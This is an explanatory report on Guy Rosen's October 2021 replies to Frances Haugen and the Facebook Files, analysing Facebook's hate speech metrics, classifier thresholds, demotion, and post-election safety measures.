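# Guy Rosen's replies to the Facebook Files and Frances Haugen, October 2021

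## What were Rosen's two posts answering?

In October 2021 Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, published two posts on the company's website answering two of the charges that followed a leak of internal documents. Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, had copied tens of thousands of pages of the company's research and passed them to the Wall Street Journal and to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the law in US financial markets. The first post, on 17 October, answered the charge that Facebook removed very little of the hate speech on its platform while giving the public the opposite impression. The second, on 22 October, answered the charge that the company switched off emergency safety measures too early after the November 2020 presidential election, in the weeks before Donald Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January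 2021, when Congress was confirming Joe Biden's victory.

### Rosen and the integrity organisation

Rosen joined Facebook in 2013, when the company bought Onavo, a start-up he had founded in Israel with Roi Tiger. According to Calcalist's *Guy Rosen, Meta's CISO and top Israeli executive, announces departure*, he first led growth programmes and later led efforts to combat abuse across the company's platforms. Facebook called this work integrity. It covered hate speech, incitement to violence, misinformation, fake accounts and covert influence campaigns, and it relied on software that looks for rule-breaking posts and on people who judge posts by hand. Rosen became the first chief information security officer of Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, in 2022, left in 2026, and has since joined the board of Hello Heart, a heart-health company, as mako's *אחרי 13 שנה* (2026) reported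 on 6 December.

Haugen had worked in Civic Integrity, a unit of roughly 300 people that dealt with risks to elections and contested decisions about politicians' posts. In December 2020, while false claims about the election result were still circulating, Facebook broke up the unit and moved its staff into Central Integrity, a larger organisation under Rosen, according to internal memos reported by The Information.

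Haugen and Rosen have described that reorganisation in opposite terms. Haugen told the Senate that it "felt like a betrayal" of people who had sacrificed a great deal to keep the election safe. Rosen replied in a statement to TIME magazine, whose article the blog American Power (2021) reposted: "We did not disband Civic Integrity." He said Facebook had integrated the team into a bigger one so that methods pioneered for elections could be used on other subjects, such as health. Both accounts can be true, since the unit stopped existing but its work continued elsewhere. Former employees, quoted in Nieman Lab's roundup of the coverage, told the press that management made the change because it had grown tired of the team's criticisms. The reorganisation set off the leak; in Tech Policy Press' *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect*, Haugen told Horwitz that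 she had first contacted him on the day Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity.

### What Haugen copied and where it went

Haugen is a data scientist who had worked at Google, Pinterest and Yelp before Facebook recruited her in 2019. She told the CBS programme 60 Minutes that she had lost a friend to online conspiracy theories, and she made work on misinformation a condition of taking the job. She resigned in April 2021 and left in May.

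Most of what Haugen copied came from Facebook's internal employee forum, which most of the company's staff could read, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Calls Devastating '60 Minutes' Whistleblower Segment 'Misleading'*. The material consists of research reports, employee discussions and drafts of presentations to senior management. A number from the leak is usually one team's estimate, written for colleagues who knew the context, and another team may have disagreed with it.

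The Journal used the documents for a series called the Facebook Files, which began on 13 September 2021. Its central finding, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Wall Street Journal publishes the Facebook Files* (2021), was that Facebook knew "in acute detail" that flaws in its platforms caused harm.

The documents also went to the SEC, where Haugen's lawyers filed at least eight complaints in September. The SEC can act when a company deceives its investors, but it does not police hate speech, so each complaint compares something Facebook had said in public with something its employees had written in private. John Tye, one of the lawyers, explained in CBS News' *Whistleblower*, the transcript of the 60 Minutes broadcast, that a publicly traded company must not lie to its investors or withhold material information. Information is material, roughly, if it would matter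 to someone deciding whether to buy the shares. The Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law of 2010, protects employees who take internal documents to the agency to report such deception.

A complaint of this kind is an allegation and decides nothing. The SEC has to review it, but Just Security's *SEC Complaints* notes that the agency then chooses for itself whether to open an investigation. Two of the eight complaints bear on Rosen's posts:

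- The complaint on hate speech removal alleges that Facebook misled investors by advertising that it found over 90 percent of the hate speech it identified before anyone reported it, when an internal estimate put the share of all hate speech it acted on at as little as 3 to 5 percent.
- The complaint on the election and January 6 alleges that Facebook misled investors about its part in spreading misinformation and violent extremism. Among the evidence is an experiment that CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* describes. Facebook researchers set up new test accounts that followed mainstream conservative pages, including those of Fox News and Donald Trump, and within two days Facebook's page recommendations to those accounts included conspiracy material.

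### The exchange, September to October 2021

The Journal's series opened with other subjects. The first story, on 13 September, described XCheck, a programme that shielded celebrities and politicians from Facebook's ordinary rules. The second, a day later, was about Instagram's effects on teenage girls, and the third was about how Facebook ranked the News Feed, the stream of posts users see when they open the site. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* recounts that all three appeared within a week.

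The subjects of Rosen's posts became prominent on Sunday 3 October, when Haugen revealed her identity on 60 Minutes and the Journal confirmed that she was its key source. The interviewer, Scott Pelley, read out the 3 to 5 percent estimate. Haugen then said that Facebook had switched on safety systems for the election and that, as soon as it was over, "they turned them back off" or restored the old settings, putting growth ahead of safety.

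Rosen replied on Twitter the same night with the main points he would make in his first post. He wrote that Facebook had "the most comprehensive and transparent effort to fight hate speech" of any major technology company. He said the prevalence of hate speech, the estimated share of content views that are views of hate speech, was 0.05 percent and had dropped by about half over three quarters. He credited "a vast majority of the drop" to the company's efforts.

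Others at Facebook had already replied, with different arguments. Lena Pietsch, the director of policy communications, answered the charge that Facebook did too little about harmful content by citing the 40,000 people it had working on safety and security and the $13 billion it had spent since 2016. Next TV's *Facebook Calls '60 Minutes' Whistleblower Piece 'Misleading'* (2021) printed the statement, in which Pietsch added that if any research had found an exact solution to such problems, someone would have solved them long ago. Nick Clegg, then vice president for global affairs, had written to staff before the broadcast. Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, Clegg's memo, gives the 0.05 percent figure in a single sentence and discusses at greater length whether social media causes political polarization at all. Rosen later made that figure the main answer, which moved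 the argument from effort and motive to a measured result that outsiders could try to check.

Haugen testified before a Senate subcommittee on Tuesday 5 October. The senators concentrated on harm to children, and the two charges that concern Rosen got less attention there than they had on television.

On Sunday 17 October, the Journal published another article, this time on Facebook's use of artificial intelligence to enforce its rules. Fox Business carried the opening in *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*. Executives had long promised that AI would deal with hate speech and violent images, but the Journal found that some employees had expressed doubts in writing. Facebook's systems could not consistently recognise racist rants or videos that attackers film while shooting people. The software once failed to tell cockfights from car crashes, which puzzled internal researchers for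 weeks. Employees estimated that the company removed a low single-digit percentage of the hate speech that broke its rules.

Rosen's first post, *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, appeared that same Sunday. He argued that prevalence is the most important measure of the company's record, and that it had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to about five views in every 10,000. He said removal is only one of the tools that reduce prevalence, so people who judged Facebook by leaked figures about removals were wrong to conclude that its technology was inadequate or that it had misrepresented its progress.

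In his tweets of 3 October, Rosen attributed the "vast majority" of the fall to Facebook's efforts in general. In the post, he attributed "a significant portion" of it to improved and expanded AI systems. The two claims are not interchangeable, but they do not contradict each other, because the second is about AI alone.

The election charge was the focus of new stories on Friday 22 October, when a group of news organisations began reporting on redacted copies of the documents that Haugen's lawyers had given to Congress. This wider release soon became known as the Facebook Papers. The Guardian's *Facebook crisis grows as new whistleblower and leaked documents emerge* (2021) said the stories were about the company's failure to heed internal concerns over election misinformation. It also reported that a second former employee had filed a complaint with the SEC.

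In a second post on the same day, *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, Rosen (2021) argued that the temporary measures were a small part of a strategy that Facebook had begun planning two years ahead and had designed to last until the new president took office. He wrote that responsibility for the attack on the Capitol lay with the people who broke the law and those who incited them, and that it was "absurd" to blame how Facebook had carried out one item in that strategy.

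On the election, Rosen was closer to his colleagues than he had been on hate speech. Pietsch had already told 60 Minutes that the emergency steps were part of a longer and larger strategy, and Clegg had told staff that responsibility rested "squarely with the perpetrators". Rosen added a public list of sixteen things Facebook had done for the election, from registering voters to pausing political advertising, with the disputed temporary measures listed last.

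Rosen named neither Haugen nor the Journal in either post. In the first he referred to "leaked documents" and "recent reporting", and in the second he did not say who was doing the blaming. Which report each post answers therefore has to be inferred from its date and subject. The inference is safe for the first post, and Gizmodo made it at the time. The second post answers a charge Haugen had made on television nearly three weeks earlier, but its timing suggests that the new stories were the immediate prompt.

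### How a classifier decides what happens to a post

In both posts, Rosen assumes some knowledge of how Facebook's automated moderation worked. Its central part was the classifier, a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a post is to break a given rule. Engineers train a classifier on posts that people have already labelled as violations or as harmless. It can then score a new post before any user complains.

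The score determines what happens next. If it is above a set level, called the confidence threshold, the system deletes the post automatically. A post that scores somewhat lower may stay up, but Facebook shows it to fewer people, which is called demotion. The system can also send an uncertain post to a human reviewer, who decides whether it breaks the rule. If the score is low, the system does nothing. Rosen also mentioned that Facebook may stop recommending groups, pages or people that regularly post material likely to break the rules. According to the Journal's article, Facebook did not punish accounts when it only demoted their posts.

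Deleting every post that looks suspicious would also remove innocent ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the scores are accurate, so that of every 100 posts with a score of 0.8, 80 are hate speech and 20 are not. If Facebook sets the threshold for automatic deletion at 0.8, it deletes all 100, including the 20 innocent posts, but if it sets the threshold at 0.95, it automatically deletes none of them. Demotion is a compromise in which fewer people see the 80 hateful posts, and the 20 innocent ones lose some of their audience but stay up.

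Facebook chose a high threshold. Rosen defended the choice by saying that the 20 are likely to be people who describe hate speech they have suffered, or who quote it to condemn it, and whose posts therefore resemble hate speech. As a result, much of what the classifier flags as possible hate speech stays on the platform. A demoted post does not count as a removal, even if few people then see it.

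Facebook also lowered the threshold during the election. Rosen's list of temporary measures, which employees called "break the glass" measures after the instruction on a fire alarm, included automatically removing suspect posts "at lower confidence levels" than usual, before any reviewer had looked at them. In the example, this means lowering the threshold from 0.95 towards 0.8. Facebook then removes more incitement while it is still spreading, along with more harmless posts. Rosen did not dwell on the harmless posts, but Clegg had told staff in an internal memo that the emergency measures were "blunt instruments", like closing all of a town's roads because of a threat somewhere in one neighbourhood.

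## If Facebook removed so little hate speech, how could Rosen say the problem had halved?

Rosen could say so because he was counting views. Facebook can show a hateful post to fewer people without deleting it, so views of hate speech can fall by half while nearly all of the posts stay up. The leaked estimates were of how much hate speech Facebook deleted. The figure of over 90 percent that Facebook had advertised was the share of deleted posts that its software found before users did.

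### The three fractions

Each measure divides one quantity by another, and no two of them share a denominator.

- Prevalence = views of hate speech ÷ views of all content.
- Proactive detection rate = hate speech that Facebook removed and had found before anyone reported it ÷ all the hate speech that Facebook removed.
- Removal rate = hate speech that Facebook removed ÷ all the hate speech on the platform.

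Facebook published the first two but never the third. *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*, by Facebook product manager Arcadiy Kantor (2020), defined the first two in the same terms.

The proactive detection rate can be far higher than the removal rate. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that users post 10,000 pieces of hate speech and Facebook removes 400 of them. Its software found 388 of those before any user complained, and users reported the other 12. The proactive detection rate is 388/400, or 97 percent. The removal rate is 400/10,000, or 4 percent. The proactive detection rate leaves out the 9,600 posts that stay up, so it would be 97 percent however many of them there were.

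Prevalence depends on views. Suppose each of the 9,600 remaining posts gets 100 views, for a total of 960,000, and all content together gets 960 million views. (This ignores the few views the 400 removed posts got before they came down.) Prevalence is then 0.1 percent. Now suppose Facebook demotes 6,000 of the remaining posts, so that each gets 20 views instead of 100, and other content takes their place in people's feeds. The demoted posts get 120,000 views and the other 3,600 still get 360,000, for a total of 480,000. Prevalence halves to 0.05 percent, but the removal rate is still 4 percent because Facebook has not deleted any more posts.

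These prevalence figures are close to the real ones. Kantor reported 0.10 to 0.11 percent for July to September 2020, the first prevalence figure Facebook had published for hate speech. Rosen's 0.05 percent was for April to June 2021.

Deleting 4 percent of hateful posts can also prevent much more than 4 percent of the views, if Facebook deletes the posts that would have been seen most. Kantor wrote that Facebook prioritizes posts for review partly by virality, or how fast they are spreading. Suppose the 400 deleted posts were about to go viral and would have drawn 2,400 views each. Deleting them prevents 960,000 views, as many as all the other hateful posts received before the demotions. Demotion and selective deletion could therefore each produce a large fall in prevalence despite a low removal rate, but Rosen's post has no figures showing how much each contributed.

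### What the leaked estimates counted

The oldest of the leaked estimates is from mid-2019, when a senior engineer wrote that Facebook took action against about 2 percent of the hate speech on the platform. The document is undated, but Amnesty International (2022) found that the comments on it are all from July 2019. In a passage published by CBS News, the engineer also expected that without a major change in strategy, it would be very hard to get beyond 10 to 20 percent in the short to medium term.

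The better-known figure of 3 to 5 percent is from March 2021. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* reprints what appears to be the passage behind it, and the range combines two estimates. The employees thought Facebook was deleting less than 5 percent of hate speech, and they called that optimistic because earlier, more rigorous attempts had produced estimates closer to 3 percent. They put the share at around 0.6 percent for violence and incitement, a separate category in Facebook's rules.

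Sources differ on whether the estimates measured posts or views. The complaint to the SEC quotes employees referring to hate speech "posted to Facebook", which suggests a count of posts. Geek News Central's *Facebook Still Has A Problem With Hate Speech* (2021) reports that the Journal described the 2021 estimate as a share of views, and ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech* (2021) reports the same for the 2019 estimate.

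| Estimate | Date | In the employees' words | As the Journal reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2% | Mid-2019 | Share of hate speech that Facebook took action against | Share of views of hate speech; automated removal only |
| 3 to 5% | March 2021 | Share of hate speech posted that Facebook deleted | Share of views of hate speech; removal by AI systems |
| 0.6% | March 2021 | Share of violence and incitement that Facebook deleted | Share of rule-breaking content; removal by AI systems |

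Counting views could make Facebook look worse than it was, because posts that are deleted sooner collect fewer views. If the employees counted only the views that posts drew before deletion, a system that removed half of all hate speech the instant it appeared would score zero. The published extracts do not show whether the employees corrected for this. Rosen did not raise the point, although it would have helped him.

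It also matters whether the estimates cover every deletion or only those made by software alone. The Journal's version is limited to AI. The employees wrote only "we're deleting," though their memo goes on to discuss classifiers that delete automatically. The Next Web's *Facebook wants you to believe its AI is working against hate speech* (2021) reported that Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal that AI removal was one of several methods and that the company also makes problematic posts less visible. Neither Stone's reply nor Rosen's post included a removal rate for software and human reviewers combined.

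The published 97 percent doesn't show that software deleted nearly all the hate speech Facebook removed. It is the share of removed posts that software found before users reported them, with users reporting the other 3 percent, and it includes posts that a human reviewer then decided to remove. It therefore can't establish that the leaked figures cover nearly all removals. Kantor said that AI often handled the straightforward cases and sent the more nuanced ones to people. The most reasonable reading is that the leaked figures are mainly about automatic deletion, and that the full removal rate was higher by an unknown amount. It would have to be many times higher to resemble the 90-odd percent that the public had heard.

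### Rosen's argument in the 17 October post

Rosen did not dispute any of these estimates, only the conclusions that others drew from them.

Rosen began with the tools other than deletion, such as demotion and human review. In his view, critics who looked only at deletions were measuring just part of Facebook's work against hate speech. The example above shows why this is a fair point, but Rosen didn't say how many posts Facebook demoted or by how much.

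Internal documents from 2019 give some reason to doubt how well demotion worked then. The engineer who estimated 2 percent also wrote, in a passage that Amnesty International quotes, that Facebook could not target such content for demotion without significant collateral damage. Bloomberg News' *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content* describes a calculation in another internal report, from October of that year, that demoting a harmful post by even 90 percent might not be enough. Facebook's ranking system, which favours posts that attract comments and shares, amplified some posts hundreds of times. A post amplified 300 times would still be amplified 30 times after a 90 percent demotion, and might remain near the top of a user's feed. Both documents predate the fall in prevalence, so Facebook may have improved the tool in between, but Rosen gave no figures to show that it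 had.

Rosen then defended the high threshold for automatic deletion as protection for people who describe or condemn hate speech. The March 2021 memo discusses the same trade-off. It says that training a classifier on a hundred thousand labelled pieces of content and letting it delete at 95 percent precision was "just never going to make much of a dent". Precision is the share of deleted posts that break the rule, so at 95 percent, 5 in every 100 deletions are mistakes.

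Rosen and the employees who wrote the memo agree that software allowed so few mistakes will leave most hate speech up. Rosen therefore wanted the company judged by something other than deletion, while the employees wanted it to change its approach. Rosen did not say how many innocent posts Facebook would remove at a lower threshold, or how much more hate speech it would catch, so his readers could not tell whether the company had balanced the two well.

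The threshold also doesn't explain the failures in languages for which Facebook had no working classifier. One of Haugen's complaints, excerpted by CBS News, quotes employees who wrote that much anti-Muslim content was never flagged because Facebook lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers. Kissane quotes an internal study of Afghanistan that put the action rate for hate speech at 0.23 percent. Software neither deletes nor demotes a post that no classifier has scored, and reviewers don't see it unless a user reports it. The other tools in Rosen's list were also mostly missing for people using these languages.

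Rosen then turned to the proactive detection rate, which he said people were misconstruing. It had risen from 23.6 percent in the last quarter of 2017, the first Facebook reported, to over 97 percent. He conceded the critics' main point by acknowledging that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

This is why Rosen preferred prevalence, which he said Facebook had consistently described as the most important metric. But Facebook published no prevalence figure for hate speech until November 2020, although it had reported the more flattering proactive rate since its figures for late 2017. Media Matters, a group that monitors US media, objected that outsiders could not verify the prevalence figure and said it was debatable whether that metric mattered most.

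### The critics' case against the 97 percent

Haugen set out the objection most plainly on 25 October, before a committee of the UK Parliament that was examining a draft law on online safety. In the transcript, the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill's *Consideration of government’s draft Online Safety Bill* (2021), she explained that people expect the fraction to be the hate speech Facebook caught divided by all the hate speech that exists. What Facebook reports is the hate speech its "robots" got, divided by that same amount plus what users reported and Facebook took down. She accepted that the 97 percent was true. "The question we want answered", she said, was whether Facebook took the hate speech down, and there the number she had seen was 3 to 5 percent. (She gave 0.8 percent for inciting violence, slightly above the figure in the memo.)

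The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had made much the same argument in Wired on 15 October, two days before Rosen's post, accusing Facebook of "deceptive math". Giansiracusa conceded that the company had not technically lied, but objected that it had advertised a percentage that sounds like a removal rate and is not one, when society's interest is in the hate speech that stays up. Rochefort and Rogoff (2021), in *Cross-checking Facebook*, written for the research group Ranking Digital Rights, likewise found the public and leaked figures "not technically contradictory", but saw them as part of a longstanding strategy of obfuscation.

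Rosen's post contains an answer to Giansiracusa, which is that prevalence measures the hate speech that stays up, weighted by how many people see it. Amnesty International later repeated Giansiracusa's criticism as if Facebook still preferred to measure its improvement at detection, an assumption that was out of date by then. The criticism does hold for the proactive rate, and can be taken further, because Facebook could raise that rate by doing less.

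According to ETCentric, the Journal reported that Facebook had cut back its review of user complaints about hate speech, which made its AI look more successful in the public figures. Suppose that in the earlier example Facebook had at first removed 112 posts after user reports instead of 12, along with the same 388 that software found. The proactive rate would have been 388/500, or 77.6 percent, and the removal rate 5 percent. If Facebook then cuts the staff who read complaints, and 100 of the user-reported posts stay up, the proactive rate rises to 97 percent while the removal rate falls to 4 percent.

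Facebook had a financial motive for such a cut. Human review of hate speech cost $2 million a week in 2019, or $104 million a year, according to the Journal's figures in ITPro's *Facebook claims AI managed to reduce hate speech by 50%*. The article also noted that Facebook had not answered the claim that it relied on AI because of costs. Better detection may still explain some of the rise from 23.6 to 97 percent, since software that finds more hate speech also raises the rate. The Journal's finding does not separate that effect from the effect of the cut.

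The proactive rate also leaves out posts that users report but reviewers wrongly clear, as though no one had complained. Amnesty International recounts that United Nations investigators looking into the persecution of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, reported one Facebook post four times. The post called a human rights defender a traitor, and users were calling for him to be killed in the comments. Each time, Facebook replied that the post did not break its rules. It came down weeks later, after the investigators went through a contact at the company.

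### Which claims conflict

The 97 percent and 3 to 5 percent figures are consistent with each other and with a halving of prevalence. Just Security similarly observed that the figures in the SEC complaint on hate speech are hard to compare because executives and internal researchers framed their numbers differently.

Some public statements by Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, are harder to reconcile with the documents. In November 2018 he wrote that by the end of 2019 Facebook expected to have trained its systems to "proactively detect the vast majority of problematic content", according to Ars Technica's *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021). That forecast covered all problematic content, including what Facebook had been missing. In mid-2019 the engineer behind the 2 percent estimate wrote that the company did not have, and "possibly never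 will have", a model that captures even a majority of such harms.

Zuckerberg also switched denominators. In October 2020 he told the Senate that Facebook had gone from taking down "about 20% of the hate speech on the service" to identifying about 94 percent "of the hate speech that we ended up taking down". The second figure is the proactive rate, correctly described. The first appears to be the old proactive rate described as a removal rate. As a removal rate it is far too high, because 20 percent was the top of the range that the engineer thought Facebook might struggle to exceed. Journalists made the same mistake. Kissane collected examples from 2020, including reports in Fast Company and Bloomberg that Facebook was detecting or eliminating 95 percent of the hate speech on its platform.

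Rosen was therefore right that people misconstrued the proactive rate, but his chief executive had contributed to the confusion. Rosen denied that Facebook had deliberately misrepresented its progress, and a slip in live testimony does not prove that it had. Facebook could easily have prevented the confusion by publishing a removal rate, even a rough one, beside the other two figures, since employees had estimated one more than once. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* now lists prevalence, the amount of content acted on and the proactive rate for what the company calls hateful conduct. Readers cannot work out the removal rate from these figures, because none of them is an estimate of how many hateful posts there are.

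## How far can the prevalence figure be trusted?

Facebook's figures are good evidence that hate speech, as the company defined it, made up a much smaller share of all views in the spring of 2021 than in the summer of 2020. They are weaker evidence about why the share fell, and they can't show whether the people who saw the most hate speech saw less of it.

### How Facebook made the estimate

Facebook sampled content views, and human reviewers labelled each one by whether the content broke the hate speech rules. The share that did became the estimate for the whole site. A post with a million views was therefore far more likely to enter the sample than a post with ten. In November 2020 Rosen defended sampling views, arguing that a small amount of content can go viral very quickly, in remarks quoted in AdExchanger's *Facebook Used AI To Identify 95% Of The Hate Speech It Removed*.

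Estimating something this rare takes a large sample. In 10,000 randomly chosen views, a prevalence of 0.05 percent means about 5 views of hate speech, but the actual count could easily be 2 or 9 by chance. In a million views, the expected count is 500, and the actual count would rarely fall below 455 or above 545. Kantor gave no sample size when he introduced the measure. Still, chance is a poor explanation for a halving unless the samples were very small. Even with only 100,000 views per quarter, reviewers would have found about 105 views of hate speech in the first quarter and 50 in the last.

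Labelling is a more likely source of error. Suppose a sample of a million views includes 500 of hate speech. If reviewers miss a fifth of them, measured prevalence drops from 0.05 to 0.04 percent. If they catch all 500 but also wrongly mark one in every 10,000 harmless views, it rises to 0.06 percent. Meta acknowledged in its *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) that such mistakes could affect the result. It said at least two people label every sample and a third decides when they disagree.

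A steady error rate distorts the trend less, because reviewers who miss a fifth of the hate speech in both quarters will still find half as much in the second if the true amount halves. The trend becomes unreliable if reviewers start labelling differently in between. Meta has since reported two such cases, both in other categories. Better training raised the measured prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). In late 2025, changes to training and review made nudity on Instagram appear to rise by about half, from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Facebook mentioned no such change in its quarterly posts on the period Rosen wrote about.

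### The fall of "almost 50%"

Rosen's percentage compares the first and last rows of this series.

| Quarter | Prevalence of hate speech | Pieces of hate speech acted on | Facebook's explanation for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2020 | 0.10–0.11% | 22.1 million | First figure published |
| October–December 2020 | 0.07–0.08% | 26.9 million | Mainly changes to News Feed |
| January–March 2021 | 0.05–0.06% | 25.2 million | Changes to News Feed |
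| April–June 2021 | 0.05% | 31.5 million | Better proactive detection and changes to News Feed ranking |

The prevalence figures are consistent with the fall Rosen reported. A drop from 0.105 percent, the midpoint of the first range, to 0.05 percent is a fall of 52 percent. Rosen may have said "almost" because of rounding. If the last figure was 0.054 percent before rounding, the fall from 0.10 percent would be 46 percent.

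Facebook's first hate speech figure covered the summer of 2020, and it had no earlier figure for comparison, so outsiders can't tell whether that period was typical. The approaching US presidential election may have pushed hate speech above its usual level, in which case some fall would have followed whatever Facebook did. But the election is unlikely to explain the whole decline, which continued long afterward. Prevalence was 0.03 percent in the third quarter of 2021, according to Deccan Herald's *Hate speech content decreasing on Facebook, Instagram*, and Meta reported 0.02 to 0.03 percent for the fourth.

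### How much of the fall was due to AI?

In his post of 17 October, Rosen cited his own latest enforcement report for the claim that AI deserved credit for a "significant portion" of the drop. In that report, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021* (Rosen, 2021), he had credited both better proactive detection of hate speech and ranking changes in News Feed, without specifying how much each contributed.

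Facebook's earlier explanations gave AI detection a smaller role. Measured between midpoints, about nine-tenths of the fall came in the first two of the three quarters. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020*, Rosen (2021) attributed the improvement in the first of those quarters mainly to changes that reduced problematic content in News Feed. On a press call about the next quarter, transcribed in Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q1 2021* (2021), he again credited News Feed changes and named no other cause.

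These explanations are compatible with the October post if "AI" includes ranking. Rosen had explained in the report on the fourth quarter of 2020 that News Feed ranked each post partly by how likely it was to break the rules, which is what a classifier estimates. Ranking also used signals from people, such as survey answers and decisions to hide or report a post. AI also helped human reviewers. On the press call, Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, said that in tests during 2020 a new system had significantly improved how Facebook chose which posts to send them. So "a significant portion" is plausible, but it would be wrong to take it to mean that software found and deleted much more hate speech.

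The counts of content acted on also support Rosen's argument that deletions are a poor guide to what people see. Between the last quarter of 2020 and the first quarter of 2021, prevalence fell by about 25 percent, although Facebook acted on 1.7 million fewer pieces of hate speech. In the following quarter, Facebook acted on 25 percent more, and prevalence hardly changed. This evidence isn't conclusive, since Facebook may also have had less hate speech to delete.

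To measure the effect of each cause, Facebook would have had to compare users who received a change with similar users who did not. Haugen told the UK Parliament committee that the company ran many experiments in parallel almost continuously, so it had the means to do this. But neither Rosen's post nor his earlier tweet about the drop included such a comparison. Without one, readers can't rule out that people posted less hate speech once the election was over, or that views of other content grew faster than views of hate speech.

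### Who sees the hate speech

Even a low prevalence can mean a large number of views of hate speech. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, made this point the day after Facebook published its first prevalence figure. ADL's *Facebook's Transparency Reporting Continues to Obscure the Scope and Impact* (2020) assumed that a regular user sees 5,000 pieces of content a week. At the reported prevalence of 0.10 to 0.11 percent, about 5 of those would be hate speech. Multiplying that by the 1.82 billion people who used Facebook on an average day gave up to 10 billion views of hate speech a week, or 520 billion a year.

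The total depends on the 5,000 figure, which Facebook had not confirmed, and would halve if users saw half as much content. Under the ADL's assumption, Rosen's later figure of 0.05 percent still works out at about 237 billion views a year.

*Facebook's latest efforts to combat hate speech aren't enough, ADL says* (Abril, 2020) reports Facebook's reply that the new measure gave a broad look at overall levels of hate speech and shouldn't be used to make assumptions about the average user. That is a fair objection to the ADL's estimate of 5 pieces a week per person. It also limits what Rosen could claim, because a fall in the overall level doesn't show that any particular group of users saw less.

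Haugen raised this objection before the UK committee eight days after Rosen's post. She said that users at the 95th and 99th percentiles of exposure have a radically different experience from the median user, and that the people who commit violence are among those who see the most dangerous content. She gave a figure only for misinformation, saying that 4 percent of Facebook's user segments received 80 percent of it. She said hate speech was concentrated in the same way.

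If the same split held for hate speech and everyone viewed the same amount of content, an overall prevalence of 0.05 percent would mean that the most exposed 4 percent of users saw hate speech in 1 of every 100 views, and everyone else in about 1 of every 10,000. Facebook could then halve the overall figure without helping the most exposed users much, if it did so by showing less hate speech to people who disliked it. Rosen had written that the ranking changes helped tailor News Feed to each person's preferences, and Deccan Herald quotes a company statement that credited "improved personalization" for part of the later decline. Facebook published no breakdown showing whether heavily exposed users benefited.

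Haugen also doubted the prevalence numbers themselves, because Facebook's software detected hate speech so poorly. That argument is weaker, because a reviewer who labels a sampled view can recognise hate speech that every classifier missed. Poor detection therefore doesn't by itself make the prevalence estimate too low.

Poor language coverage is a more serious problem. In 2022 Meta said its sample included multiple languages but not all, and came from the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90 percent of views. Even a country the sample covers may barely affect the global figure. Suppose a country accounts for 0.1 percent of all views, and 2 percent of its views are of hate speech, forty times the global rate. It adds only 0.002 percentage points to the total, which is lost in rounding. The 0.23 percent action rate that Kissane quotes for Afghanistan is therefore consistent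 with a low and falling global prevalence.

All these figures also depend on Facebook's own definition of hate speech. In 2020 Monika Bickert, who led Facebook's content policy, suggested that the whole industry could use prevalence as a standard, and that lawmakers might consider it when revising the law on platforms' liability, as reported in Axios' *Facebook says very few people actually see hate speech on its platform*. But a company judged by prevalence could improve its result by narrowing its definition of hate speech. Facebook was broadening its definition in 2020, having recently banned Holocaust denial and some racial stereotypes. That would tend to raise measured prevalence, so a narrower definition is not an obvious explanation for the fall.

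### The checks Rosen cited

Rosen supported the figure in his post by citing a group of international experts and an audit by the accounting firm EY, but neither the experts nor EY had checked the numbers he was defending.

The experts, seven academics in fields such as law, criminology and economics, reported in May 2019 as the Data Transparency Advisory Group. Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019) explains that Facebook paid them a fixed fee before they wrote their assessment, so the payment did not depend on their conclusions. They assessed the measures in Facebook's first two enforcement reports, from 2018, two years before the company published a prevalence figure for hate speech.

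The group found the measures reasonable and compared prevalence to the crime statistics that governments publish. *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (Plumb, 2019) states that the group also judged Facebook's process for checking its reviewers to be well designed "if executed as described". The group could not confirm that Facebook executed it that way. Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) states that the group had no access to user data and did not audit the data underlying the measures.

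Two of the group's fifteen recommendations anticipated the dispute of October 2021. One was that Facebook report the content it acted on as a share of the estimated total of violating content, which is close to the removal rate that critics later wanted. Facebook replied that it could not reliably count violating posts from a sample of views. Posts that few people see rarely enter such a sample, so each one that does must represent many others, and the estimate varies widely. A reliable count would have required a separate labelling effort, which Facebook did not consider a priority.

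The other was to publish prevalence for separate groups of users. Facebook answered that its sampling method might not allow this, and the arithmetic partly supports that answer. Haugen suggested dividing the US into 600 communities. A sample of a million views spread evenly across them would include fewer than 1,700 from each, and at a prevalence of 0.05 percent, most communities would have one view of hate speech or none. Haugen said that Facebook's system for dividing users into segments already produced many statistics about harmful content. Those probably relied on classifiers, which can score every post but miss much of the hate speech. Publishing prevalence for a few large countries or languages would have been easier and would have answered part of the criticism.

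The EY audit was still under way. In February 2021, Rosen had described it as an audit of "our content moderation systems" and said it would validate the published numbers. *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics* (Sarang, 2020), in an update three days after his October post, said that EY would examine figures for the fourth quarter of 2021. The entire decline Rosen had described came before that quarter.

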